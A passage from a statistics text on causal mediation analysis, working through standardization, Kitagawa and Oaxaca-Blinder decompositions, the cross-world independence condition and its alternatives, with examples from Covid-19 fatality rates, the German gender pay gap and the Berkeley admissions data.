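By 12 March, Italy's rates had overtaken China's among patients aged 70 and over but not among younger ones. Italy's rates would still have been better than China's for patients with the ages of China's cases, but worse for patients with the ages of Italy's cases. A week later both direct effects were positive. The pure indirect effect stayed between about 3 and 3.5 points throughout, so the changing age mix of Italy's cases explains little of the rise. By 26 May the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect added up to 7.3 of the 11.4 points. The remaining 4.2 points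 were mediated interaction, which arose because Italy's rates exceeded China's most at the ages where Italy also had a much larger share of its cases than China did.

The direct effect changed sign around the time that observers described hospitals in northern Italy as close to collapse. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention the coincidence but call any explanation speculative, with good reason. A case fatality rate counts only people who tested positive, and who gets tested depends on the country and the patient's age. A country that tests only the seriously ill will report a higher rate at every age. On the Diamond Princess, where 3,063 tests covered most of the 3,711 people on board, 318 of the 619 detected cases had no symptoms and the fatality rate was 1.1 per cent. Deaths also lag behind diagnoses. Dudel, Riffe and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring trends and differences in COVID-19 case-fatality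 rates using decomposition methods*, point out that the rate should rise once containment works, because new cases slow down while earlier patients are still dying.

Estimates of the infection fatality rate, which includes infected people whom ordinary testing missed, support the same conclusion in Lombardy, one of the worst-hit regions. Comparing infections before and after 16 March, von Kügelgen and colleagues get a natural direct effect of −1.57 points, so the risk to an infected person of a given age seems to have fallen. The two measures follow different timetables and Lombardy isn't all of Italy, but the sign change in the national figures is only weak evidence that treatment got worse.

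The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect have opposite signs in 64 of the 132 ordered pairs formed by the twelve populations. This is about half, as one would expect if a country's age-specific fatality had little to do with the ages of its cases. The correlation between the two effects is also weak (0.17). When the effects have opposite signs, the ranking of two countries by overall fatality can be a poor guide to their ranking at equal ages.

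### Standardization, Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder

Statisticians had been doing this arithmetic for more than a century before anyone defined a natural direct effect. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) begins its history in January 1844, when the actuary Neison objected to a proposal to compare the health of English districts by the average age at death. No two districts had the same age distribution, so Neison calculated what each district's average would have been with the population of the metropolis. This is direct standardization, which applies a group's own rates to the ages of a standard population. If the standard population is group 0, the result is the crossed mean.

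Neison also described the opposite calculation, indirect standardization, which applies the standard population's rates to the ages of the group under study. Epidemiologists usually report both as ratios. For Italy on 9 March, the direct ratio is 682 / 1,023 = 0.67, and the indirect ratio, called the standardized mortality ratio, is 357 / 446 = 0.80. On the ratio scale, the direct ratio corresponds to the natural direct effect and the indirect ratio to the total direct effect. Keiding and Clayton explain that the direct ratio estimates a causal risk ratio for the unexposed population, and the indirect ratio estimates one for the exposed population, if people of the same age from either group would face the same risks under the same exposure.

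The standard can be a population other than the two groups being compared. *The confounded crude case-fatality rates (CFR) for COVID-19* (Green, Peer and colleagues, 2020) used the combined cases of seven countries. Unadjusted case-fatality rates ranged from 0.82 per cent in Israel to 14.20 per cent in Italy, a ratio of 17, while standardized rates ranged from 4.20 per cent in China to 10.80 per cent in Italy, a ratio of 2.6. Israel's unadjusted rate was about a third of China's, but its standardized rate was slightly higher than China's.

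In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa turned standardization into a way of splitting a difference between two rates. In the two-component version, one component weights the gaps in rates by the average of the two groups' shares, and the other weights the gaps in shares by the average of their rates. The first is therefore the mean of the natural and total direct effects, and the second is the mean of the pure and total indirect effects. For Italy on 26 May they are 5.9 and 5.5 points. They add up to the total because the method gives half of the mediated interaction to each, but this hides the difference between the natural direct effect and the total direct effect, which are 3.8 and 8.0 points. Using this method, Dudel and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of the gap between Italy (14.0 per cent) and South Korea (2.2 per cent) in June 2020 to the ages of the cases, but more than 90 per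 cent of the rise within Italy since March to higher fatality at given ages.

The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published a regression version in 1973, without knowing of Kitagawa's paper. Fit a line for each group, Y = u₀ + w₀M in group 0 and Y = u₁ + w₁M in group 1, and let m₀ and m₁ be the groups' average mediator values. The difference in average outcomes is then the sum of two parts:

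explained = w₁ × (m₁ − m₀)

unexplained = (u₁ − u₀) + (w₁ − w₀) × m₀

The unexplained part has the same formula as the natural direct effect in a linear model, and the explained part matches the total indirect effect. If we use w₀ in the explained part instead, it becomes the pure indirect effect and the remainder becomes the total direct effect. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method and Oaxaca and Blinder's coincide exactly when the outcome is binary, every explanatory variable is categorical, and the analyst fits linear regressions by ordinary least squares. Kitagawa's method is then a special case of Oaxaca and Blinder's.

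Reading any of these methods causally requires no extra arithmetic, but it does require extra assumptions about what affects what. Mediation analysis assumes that the explanatory variables lie between the group and the outcome. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies Oaxaca-Blinder to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, stresses that the decomposition doesn't make this assumption. *Gender Differences in Wage Expectations* (2020) equates the explained part with the indirect effect and the unexplained part with the direct effect, provided that gender and the mediators are both exogenous, meaning that no hidden common causes distort the comparison. Even then, the direct effect may run through unmeasured mediators, such as personality. Oaxaca's original paper treated the unexplained part of the wage gap as an estimate of discrimination, which is a much stronger claim.

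Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, give the explained part another causal interpretation, as the amount by which a disparity would fall if somebody changed the distribution of the explanatory variables. This requires knowing the effect of those variables on the outcome, but not the effect of group membership.

### The gender pay gap in Western Germany

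In *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*, Didden (2024) applies this approach to 11,924 employed people in a 2017 household survey. Women earned 16.96 euros an hour on average and men 21.94, a gap of 22.7 per cent. The analysis uses the logarithm of wages, and women's average log wage is 8.9 per cent below men's. The reductions below refer to this smaller gap, so they don't translate directly into euros.

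The ten mediators cover education, work experience, time with the company, full-time work, flexible hours, industry, leading positions, job prestige and whether the job requires a degree. Didden fitted models of wages and mediators, simulated each person's wage 300 times under a changed distribution of mediators, and averaged the results.

In the first scenario, women get the job characteristics and work experience of men of the same age and education. The wage gap falls by 71.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 63.4 to 80.2), from 8.9 to 2.5 per cent. In the second, both sexes get the distribution of all ten mediators in the whole sample, and the gap falls by 85.6 per cent (69.4 to 104.0), to 1.3 per cent. But 59 per cent of this reduction comes from lower wages for men. Giving both sexes the whole sample's distribution of full-time employment alone would close 30 per cent of the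 gap, and nine-tenths of that reduction would come from lower wages for men. Equalizing education alone would widen the gap.

The first scenario resembles a natural direct effect with men as the reference group, because women get men's jobs but keep their own relationship between jobs and pay. However, it is an interventional effect, in which each woman gets mediator values drawn at random from comparable men, and it starts from the observed gap rather than an effect of gender. Didden chose this approach partly because it is unclear what changing a person's gender would mean. The estimates still assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediators and wages, which is doubtful because ambition or health might. They also assume that wages for each kind of job would stay the same if many more women worked full-time.

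### Whether to fix the mediator at all

When the raw difference and the direct effect have opposite signs, an analyst has to decide which one answers the question. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, illustrate this with 1,000 simulated men. High blood pressure affects 27.2 per cent of those with low birth weight and 36.2 per cent of the others, so low birth weight looks protective. But it looks harmful among men of similar current weight, with rates of 23.1 against 19.9 per cent among those who weigh 90 kg or less, and 56.9 against 55.0 per cent among heavier men. If both groups are given the distribution of current weight found among men with high birth weight, the difference changes from −9.0 points to +2.6.

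Arah (2008) replies in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* that no statistic can settle the matter, because the same table is consistent with two causal explanations. If birth weight affects adult weight, then adult weight is a mediator and the raw difference gives the total effect. If instead birth weight does not affect adult weight, and some unmeasured factor, possibly genetic, affects both, then the adjusted figure gives the total effect.

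Age in the Covid-19 comparisons raises the same problem. Green and colleagues treat it as a confounder and conclude that unadjusted fatality rates have no real use for comparing countries, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues treat it as a mediator and the unadjusted difference as the total effect. Green and colleagues' position is reasonable if the aim is to compare hospitals. But if a government failed to protect its care homes, its cases would be older, and fixing age would remove the effect of that failure from the comparison. The evidence is mixed on how far the age of cases depends on such failures. The ranking of the twelve populations by indirect effect closely follows their ranking by median age, with a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that demography matters most. Yet Dudel and colleagues note that people over 80 make up about 7 per cent of the population in both Italy and Germany,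 but 25 per cent of confirmed cases in Italy and 11 per cent in Germany.

In studies of pay discrimination, the mediator may be a result of discrimination. In Didden's sample, 27 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women hold leading positions. Suppose a firm with the same shares pays everyone 30 euros an hour in a leading position and 18 euros otherwise. Men then average 21.24 euros and women 19.44, a raw difference of 1.80 euros, but the natural direct effect of sex with position held fixed is zero. If the firm got those shares by promoting men over equally able women, the whole gap is due to discrimination, and the direct effect includes none of it.

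The zero direct effect shows, as the raw difference alone could not, that the firm doesn't pay women less for the same job, so changing promotions might help a lot but changing pay scales would not. The raw difference measures how much worse off women are, while a court deciding whether two people in the same post get equal pay needs something closer to the direct effect.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness often ask which paths from a protected characteristic to the outcome are unfair, and count only the influence along those paths as discrimination, as von Kügelgen and colleagues describe. An analyst would then fix the mediators on acceptable paths and let the others vary. The usual reading of the Berkeley admissions figures, for example, treats an applicant's choice of department as acceptable and so holds it fixed. The method depends on a moral judgement that the data can't supply. Work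 experience is a hard case. Didden suggests that its large contribution may reflect the penalty for career breaks to raise children or care for relatives, and people disagree about whether that penalty is unfair.

Many mediators reflect both fair and unfair causes. Some women may freely choose a lower-paid occupation, while employers keep others out of a better one. If the direct effect counts as unfair, and the fair and unfair parts of the indirect effect both point the same way as the direct effect, the unfair part of the gap lies between the direct effect and the raw difference. That is a strong reason to publish both figures and list the mediators held fixed. In Didden's first scenario, the raw difference is 8.9 per cent and the direct effect is 2.5 per cent. A reader who saw only the direct effect could not tell that it was calculated with men's promotions and working hours taken as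 given.

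## When the result can be read as a causal effect

The mediation formula turns any table of outcome rates and mediator shares into a number. That number equals the natural direct effect only under four conditions on the common causes (confounders) of the three variables:

- No unmeasured factor influences both the group and the outcome.
- No unmeasured factor influences both the group and the mediator.
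- No unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome.
- The group does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, measured or not.

Other effects require fewer conditions. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* explains that the total effect requires only the condition about group and outcome, while the controlled direct effect requires that condition and the one about mediator and outcome.

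A 2026 study of cardiac arrests outside hospital, *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, lists all four conditions and concedes that its own data fail one of them. The group is whether a bystander gave chest compressions, the mediator is whether the patient's heart restarted before hospital, and the outcome is how well the brain recovered. It is easy to imagine how each condition could fail:

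- **Group and outcome.** Bystanders may step in more often in rich districts, whose hospitals also give better care afterwards. Compressions would then get credit for the hospitals' work.
- **Group and mediator.** A city that trains its residents in resuscitation may also have fast ambulances, which restart more hearts. The estimated effect of compressions on restarting the heart would be too large.
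- **Mediator and outcome.** Among patients who got the same help, younger ones may be more likely both to regain a pulse and to recover mentally. The benefit of restarting the heart would be overstated, and the direct effect would be wrong as a result.
- **A common cause that the group affects.** Ambulance crews record the heart's rhythm after the compressions have begun, and the compressions may have changed it. The rhythm probably also influences both restarting and recovery.

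Ordinary methods can't solve the problem with the heart's rhythm. Rhythm confounds the relationship between the mediator and the outcome if the analysts ignore it, but adjusting for it removes any effect the compressions had on the brain by changing the rhythm, which is part of the direct effect. The study reports the rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound, not as corrected estimates.

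Randomizing the group removes confounding between the group and the mediator and between the group and the outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* points out that it doesn't remove confounding between the mediator and the outcome, because people's mediator values aren't randomly assigned. An experimenter could randomize the mediator too, but Miles (2022) observes in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that the experiment would then no longer show how the group changes the mediator, which is part of any indirect effect.

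Two further requirements concern mainly whether the question makes sense, rather than confounding. First, group 1 must have members at every mediator level that occurs in group 0. If nobody in new shoes had picked the easy route, there would be no success rate to apply to the 80 per cent of old-shoe climbers who did. Second, "setting the mediator to m" must have a definite meaning. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (Lok, 2015) cites the example of body mass index, where there are many ways to bring a person to 25 and each may affect their health differently.

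### How holding a mediator fixed can create a gap

A hidden common cause of mediator and outcome does more than add error. It can produce a direct effect where none exists. Suppose that the climbing wall's new shoes make visitors bolder but do nothing for their climbing. Half of the visitors are strong and half are weak, and nobody records which. Strong climbers reach the top of the hard route half the time. Weak climbers reach the top of the easy route half the time but succeed on the hard route only one time in ten. In old shoes every strong climber takes the hard route and every weak one the easy route. In new shoes half of the weak climbers try the hard route as well. With 200 visitors in each group, we would expect:

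| | Old shoes | New shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong climbers on the hard route | 50 of 100 succeed | 50 of 100 succeed |
| Weak climbers on the hard route | none try | 5 of 50 succeed |
| Weak climbers on the easy route | 50 of 100 succeed | 25 of 50 succeed |
| Success rate on the hard route | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Success rate on the easy route | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall success rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The true direct effect is zero, because no climber does better or worse on a given route by changing shoes. The whole loss of 10 points comes from weak climbers choosing the wrong route. But the formula gives a direct effect of 0.5 × (0.37 − 0.50), or about −7 points, and leaves only −3 for the route. The new shoes look harmful on the hard route because the people who take it in new shoes are weaker on average than those who take it in old ones. Random assignment made the two shoe groups comparable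 overall, but not the subgroups that chose the same route. If climbers' strength had been recorded, comparing strong climbers with strong and weak with weak would give a direct effect of zero.

### The Berkeley admissions data

In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 per cent of the 8,442 men and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study in its 101 departments. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell showed in 1975 that the gap more or less vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and the study found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. Here sex is the group, department is the mediator, and the direct effect of sex on admission is about zero.

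The statistician William Kruskal objected that this comparison could be misleading if a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, affected both department choice and admission. Skill in a department's subject would be another such factor. If women applied to a mathematical department only when they were exceptionally good, while men applied with ordinary grades, a fair committee would admit a larger share of the women, and equal admission rates would conceal discrimination.

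Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, appear to be the first to test the data while allowing for such a cause. Their test uses an idea from the study of instrumental variables, which are variables that influence an outcome only through a treatment. If committees ignore sex, then sex influences admission only through the choice of department, and it must obey inequalities that Pearl derived in 1995. The reasoning for one department goes as follows:

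1. Given their hidden traits, each applicant is either someone the department would admit or someone it would reject. If the committee ignores sex and the hidden traits are equally common in men and women, the shares of these two types are the same in both sexes and add up to 1.
2. The share of men who apply to the department and get in can't exceed the share of people it would admit.
3. The share of women who apply to the department and fail can't exceed the share of people it would reject.
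4. So the share of men who apply and get in, plus the share of women who apply and fail, can't exceed 1. The same holds with the sexes exchanged.

A sum above 1 would therefore show that sex affects the decision. Using data on the six largest departments, Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the observed counts, and none of them violated an inequality. The result was the same with other prior distributions and with a conventional significance test. They conclude that one cannot tell from these data whether the decisions were fair.

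The result isn't even weak evidence of Berkeley's innocence, because the test could hardly have come out otherwise. All twelve sums (two for each department) were below 0.4. A department's two sums add up to the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did, so that total is below 0.8. Even a department that admitted every man and rejected every woman would have passed. The same numbers give bounds on the controlled direct effect, the change in the admission rate if everybody applied to a given department and we changed only their sex. For each of the six departments, the data are consistent with being a woman either lowering or raising the chance of admission by 60 percentage points.

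We can learn more from the data when there are no hidden common causes, but Bhadane and colleagues argue that even then, equal admission rates within departments don't prove that sex plays no part. If a committee tossed a coin for every applicant and admitted men on heads and women on tails, it would admit both at the same rate, although sex would affect every decision. They also analysed 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.57 per cent of the men and 3.68 per cent of the women graduated with distinction. The gap persisted within academic fields. If no hidden factor influences both field and distinction, the awards were unfair. If one might, we again can't tell from the data whether they were.

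The reanalysis covers six departments, compared with 85 in the 1975 study. It also doesn't model who chose to apply to Berkeley. Bhadane and colleagues reason that allowing for this selection would only add possible explanations, so the verdict would stay the same. In a 2026 paper, *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests*, they propose tests with three outcomes for questions that data may be unable to settle.

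### Sex, race and country as causes

Nobody can assign people a sex at random, so some researchers conclude that "the effect of sex" has no clear meaning. Their principle is "no causation without manipulation", which Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) want to preserve for mediation in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. Discrimination law, however, treats such effects as meaningful. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes the usual "but-for" test, which is whether the person would have received a different outcome without the protected characteristic. Courts use testimony and documents to reconstruct what would have happened, and no one has to say how the characteristic could have been changed.

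Pearl's treatment of Berkeley offers a partial solution. He imagines that the women keep their choice of department but write "male" on the application form. An auditor could carry out this manipulation by sending committees real applications with the stated sex chosen at random. Applicants whose stated sex was changed would keep their original department, so their admission rate would be a directly observed crossed mean. The audit would need no assumption about hidden causes of department choice and admission. But it would measure only the effect of what the committee reads on the form. If a referee writes weaker letters for women, changing the form would not change the letters.

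The indirect effect is harder to interpret as causal. It depends on which department a man would have chosen if he had been a woman. Answering that requires imagining a different upbringing, and people can reasonably disagree about which parts of his life should change with it.

Analysts still need causal assumptions even if they avoid causal language. *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses benchmark tests for racial discrimination, which compare police treatment of a racial group with some baseline for that group. Because of Simpson's paradox, the resulting statistic can change or reverse when the analyst accounts for another variable. Weinberger therefore argues that, without causal assumptions, the statistic is not evidence for or against discrimination.

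A comparison of countries can be useful without a causal reading. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) defines a "standardized" direct effect and gives the comparison of death rates in two places as the familiar case, with place as the treatment. Applying Italy's age-specific death rates to China's Covid-19 cases of early 2020 gives 682 deaths, and this is arithmetic. The claim that moving those patients to Italy would have produced 682 deaths is causal, and so is the claim that giving China Italy's hospitals would have done so. These two causal claims differ because countries differ in many ways besides their hospitals. If a researcher specifies which of those differences would change, evidence can help answer the question.

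### The cross-world condition

The derivation of the mediation formula used one independence assumption that involves two conditions at once. With measured confounders C, it is that for every mediator value m,

Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), given C.

The cross-world independence condition requires that, among people with the same C, M(0) is independent of Y(1, m). Here M(0) is the mediator value a person would have in group 0, and Y(1, m) is the outcome that person would have in group 1 with the mediator set to m. Randomizing the group makes each of these independent of the group a person is assigned to, but it doesn't make them independent of each other.

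The condition generally fails when the group affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. For example, a cardiac patient might have a good heart rhythm with or without compressions. The patient's heart would be likely to restart without compressions, and the patient would be likely to recover with them, so M(0) is informative about Y(1, m). Measuring the rhythm doesn't help, because we can see each patient's rhythm only with compressions or only without them.

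Robins and colleagues construct a case in which the condition fails even though every experiment on the group and the mediator shows no confounding. Researchers select a random sample of people in a poor district for a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. They assign the drug at random within the trial, while people outside it can buy the drug in local shops. Ivermectin sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages the eyes, so the trial has a clinic, open only to participants, that treats the reaction. People's willingness to accept treatment influences who buys ivermectin outside the trial and who uses the clinic inside it. A is membership of the trial, M is taking ivermectin, and Y is poor vision nine months later.

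We can illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Half of the people are willing and half are not. Outside the trial, all the willing people take ivermectin and none of the others do. In the trial, half of the people get it.

| Risk of poor vision | Outside the trial | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| With ivermectin, willing people | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With ivermectin, unwilling people | 0.30 | 0.30 |
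| With ivermectin, average | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Without ivermectin, everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An analyst who knows nothing about willingness has only the last two rows and the fact that half of the people outside the trial take ivermectin. The formula gives a crossed mean of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30. The average outside the trial is 0.35, so the natural direct effect appears to be −5 points. In the true crossed mean, each person keeps their own choice. The willing would take ivermectin and use the clinic, with a risk of 0.10, and the others would take nothing, with a risk of 0.40. The true crossed mean is therefore 0.25, and the true effect is −10 points. The formula finds only half of the benefit because it uses the average risk with ivermectin, 0.20, instead of the risk among the willing people who would have chosen it.

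The analyst might check for hidden confounding by assigning both trial membership and ivermectin at random, which makes four arms. Their rates would be 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40, exactly as in the original data. Willingness never influences both ivermectin and vision among people in the same condition, so nothing shows up. Only testing the same people twice would reveal the crossed mean itself, and Robins and colleagues say that this is impossible except in the rare cases where a valid crossover trial is feasible. (A neural network is an exception, since a researcher can run it on the same input as often as they like, and so escapes most of these conditions.)

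### Pearl's defence and the Robins–Richardson criticism

Pearl starts from a structural model, made of the functions and noise terms that Steen and Vansteelandt also use. If nothing left out of the functions influences both the mediator and the outcome, their noise terms are independent, and cross-world independence follows without a separate assumption. The analyst then has to judge whether the mediator and the outcome share an omitted cause, rather than judge a strange statement about two worlds. A doctor or an economist can often do this from knowledge of the subject. Some have added that it's hard to think of a realistic process that meets the within-world conditions but violates the cross-world one. A defender can also say that the river-blindness case is no exception, because willingness is a common cause of taking ivermectin and of vision. On this view, the diagram that omits willingness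 is wrong, and a diagram that includes it correctly shows that the formula will fail.

Robins and Richardson point out that a four-arm experiment on group and mediator could, in principle, refute the conditions for a controlled direct effect, but no experiment on the group, the mediator and the outcome can refute the additional cross-world condition. In the river-blindness case, a careful analyst could run every such experiment, draw the diagram without a common cause, and still get the wrong natural direct effect. Robins and colleagues conclude that "this is the true causal graph" is neither true nor false until we say whether it excludes only detectable confounding or undetectable confounding too. They would assume only that there is no detectable confounding, and accept a range of answers instead of a single one. They grant that a clean four-arm experiment should make cross-world independence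 more credible.

The disagreement is about how far knowledge of a mechanism can substitute for a test. The river-blindness case refutes the claim that there are no realistic exceptions, but it requires an unusual arrangement in which one trait determines the mediator in one group and the response in the other. An analyst can look for this arrangement by asking whether the factors that determine people's mediator values in group 0 would also affect their outcomes in group 1. When people choose their own mediator values, the answer will often be yes.

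### What to estimate when a condition fails

There are several alternatives to the natural direct effect, and they answer different questions. For the river-blindness numbers they give the following results, where a negative value means less poor vision:

| Quantity | Comparison | Result | Available from the trial and the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect | clinic or no clinic, each person keeping their own choice about ivermectin | −0.10 | no |
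| Controlled direct effect | clinic or no clinic, everybody taking ivermectin | −0.10 | yes |
| Controlled direct effect | clinic or no clinic, nobody taking ivermectin | 0 | yes |
| Interventional direct effect | clinic or no clinic, a random half taking ivermectin | −0.05 | yes |
| Separable direct effect | opening the clinic to people outside the trial | −0.10 | no, but a new experiment could measure it |
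| Bounds on the natural direct effect | every value consistent with the data | −0.35 to +0.25 | yes |

**The controlled direct effect** is the effect of the group when everyone's mediator is set to the same value. Estimating it doesn't require the cross-world condition, and an analyst can adjust for a common cause of the mediator and outcome that the group affects, provided they have measured it. Its drawbacks are that it can differ for each mediator value, that someone must be able to set the mediator, and that it has no indirect counterpart. Subtracting it from the total effect gives what Robins and Greenland called the portion eliminated, the part of the effect that would disappear if everyone's mediator were fixed at that value. This is useful for policy but does not measure mediation. Miles gives an example in which the group never changes anyone's mediator and the outcome is the product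 A × M. If half of the people have M = 1, the total effect is 0.5 and the controlled direct effect at M = 0 is zero, so the portion eliminated is the whole effect even though nothing is mediated.

**The interventional direct effect** gives each person a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution in group 0 among people with the same covariates. If the group affects a common cause L of mediator and outcome, and we have measured L, the average outcome in group 1 under this draw is

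Σₘ Σₗ E[Y | 1, l, m] × P(l | 1) × P(m | 0)

within each level of the covariates. The L values come from group 1 and the mediator values from group 0. The natural direct effect has no such formula when there is an L, which explains much of the interventional effect's popularity. It suits questions about policies that would change a distribution, such as Didden's on the pay gap. One cost is that the direct and indirect parts add up to the effect of a treatment with randomly drawn mediators, which need not equal the total effect.

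Miles has a more serious objection, about the indirect effect. The US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment gave randomly chosen families in poor neighbourhoods a voucher to move somewhere less poor. Suppose half of the families would use the voucher to move, but their mental health doesn't depend on where they live. The other half would stay put with or without a voucher, but would gain one point from a better neighbourhood. The voucher improves nobody's mental health by changing their neighbourhood, so the total indirect effect is zero. The interventional version assigns neighbourhoods at random. The voucher raises the share of families assigned to better neighbourhoods from 0 to 1/2, and half of those families would gain a point, so the interventional indirect effect is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In Miles's own example, which has a yes-or-no outcome, the effect can come arbitrarily close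 to 1/4 or −1/4 although no individual's effect is mediated.

Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such a case in 2017 but thought it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", because it requires that the people whose mediator responds and the people for whom the mediator matters be entirely separate groups. Miles replies that ruling it out requires an extra assumption, and that even when the groups partly overlap, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign when every individual effect has the same sign.

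Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, show that the extreme case belongs to a general pattern. For a randomized group and a mediator with two levels, the total indirect effect minus its interventional version equals

Cov(M(1) − M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)),

the covariance between how much the group changes a person's mediator and how much the mediator changes that person's outcome. In the voucher example it is −1/4. It is zero only if the two are uncorrelated, and Yu and colleagues doubt that they usually are. Families who are good at using a voucher, for instance, may also be good at using what a new neighbourhood offers. In their simulations, one ordinary interaction between the group and a common cause is enough to make the two indirect effects differ in sign.

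They also propose a test. The natural effects add up to the total effect, and the interventional effects add up to the total with random draws. Both totals can be estimated without the cross-world condition, and if they differ, at least one natural effect differs from its interventional version. In the voucher experiment, with neighbourhood poverty and number of moves as mediators, Yu and colleagues estimated a total effect of 0.084 on a mental-health score and a total with random draws of 0.002. They call the result purely illustrative because they lacked the restricted data. Their confidence interval for the difference of 0.083 is also inconsistent. The table gives 0.069 to 0.072, which excludes the estimate, and the text gives 0.081 to 0.087. Equal totals don't establish that the natural and interventional effects are the same. In the river-blindness example, the errors in the direct and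 indirect effects cancel, so both totals are −5 points and the test would find no difference, even though the two direct effects are −10 and −5.

Lok's organic effects rely on an additional intervention that gives treated people the mediator distribution they would have had untreated and affects the outcome in no other way. Nobody has to set the mediator to a precise value. If the treatment is a drug that lowers blood pressure, the intervention might be a dose of salt that raises it again. A trial with three arms (no drug, drug, drug plus salt) could test whether the intervention meets both requirements. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. But a suitable intervention has to exist, and a common cause of the mediator and outcome that the treatment affects is still likely to bias the estimate.

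**Separable effects** do away with the mediator intervention altogether by splitting the treatment into components. Robins and colleagues write N for nicotine and O for the other contents of a cigarette. The direct effect is

E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] − E[Y(n = 0, o = 0)],

the difference in heart attacks between smoking nicotine-free cigarettes and not smoking. No one in existing data has had the other contents without the nicotine. The mediation formula can still predict the result if the two components act by the separate routes described earlier and no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and heart attacks. Among smokers with a given blood pressure, the heart attack rate then depends only on the other contents, and among non-smokers the distribution of blood pressure is the one that goes with no nicotine.

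The main advantage of this approach is that researchers can later check the prediction by giving nicotine-free cigarettes to a random sample of smokers. A similar check would have revealed the error in the river-blindness example. In that example, joining the trial gives people access to the clinic and also lets the investigators control who gets ivermectin. Opening the clinic to people outside the trial would reduce the share with poor vision from 35 to 25 per cent, but the formula predicted a fall to only 30 per cent.

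This approach requires the treatment to have components that act separately, and many treatments do not. A blog post, *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis*, covers one imperfect case, in which the direct route runs entirely through a hidden two-valued component that the treatment makes more common without determining it. The usual formula then gives the component's direct effect multiplied by the difference in how common the component is in the two groups. If 80 per cent of treated people and 20 per cent of untreated people have the component, the difference is 0.6, so a computed effect of 0.09 implies a true effect of 0.09 / 0.6 = 0.15. Since the multiplier can't exceed 1, the usual formula never overstates the size of the component's effect.

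**Bounds** give a range for the natural direct effect instead of a single value. Robins and colleagues state them for a mediator and an outcome with two values each, assuming no confounding within either world and nothing across worlds. In the climbing wall example of Table 1, 80 of 100 visitors would take the easy route in old shoes, and 70 of the 100 would succeed on the easy route in new shoes. We don't know how many visitors are in both groups, but the number must be between 50 and 70. Likewise, 20 visitors would take the hard route in old shoes and 25 would succeed on it in new ones, so between 0 and 20 are in both groups. In total, between 50 and 90 of the 100 would succeed in new shoes on the routes they would choose in old ones. In old shoes, 52 succeed, so the natural direct effect lies between −2 and +38 points. The formula's answer of +9 is inside that range, but only the assumption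 of cross-world independence singles it out.

Bounds this wide rarely settle a practical question, though here they exclude serious harm. Further assumptions can narrow them. For example, *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* considers a common cause with three levels that the treatment can move in only one direction. The answer then depends on a single unknown number in each stratum, which the analyst can vary over a plausible range as a sensitivity analysis.

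## Estimating it from a sample

The climbing-wall tables gave exact rates for two routes and had no other variables. In a real sample the mediator may be a score with many possible values, and the analyst also has to adjust for common causes of group, mediator and outcome. Few people then share any one combination of values, so the analyst needs up to three models: one for the outcome, one for the mediator, and one for group membership. The main estimators differ in which of these models they use.

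Several methodological papers test their estimators on the Job Search Intervention Study (JOBS II), a field experiment with 1,801 unemployed workers. As Steen and Vansteelandt describe it, the investigators invited 1,249 randomly chosen workers to workshops on job-search skills and sent the other 552 a booklet of tips. They expected the workshops to make people more confident about looking for work, which would reduce depression and help them find jobs. A is the invitation, M is a confidence score, and Y is either a depression score from 1 to 5 or whether the person was working more than 20 hours a week six months later. Confidence was not randomised, so the models also need covariates such as age, education, income and economic hardship.

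### Two regressions

If the mediator and the outcome are continuous and straight lines fit them well, two ordinary regressions are enough:

E[M] = a₀ + a₁A

E[Y] = b₀ + b₁A + b₂M + b₃AM

The effects follow from the coefficients as in the earlier linear model with an interaction, with a₀ as group 0's average mediator value. The table gives a worked example with a₀ = 2, a₁ = 3, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.5 and b₃ = −0.4.

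| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect | b₁ + b₃a₀ | 0.2 |
| Total indirect effect | a₁(b₂ + b₃) | 0.3 |
| Total direct effect | b₁ + b₃(a₀ + a₁) | −1.0 |
| Pure indirect effect | a₁b₂ | 1.5 |
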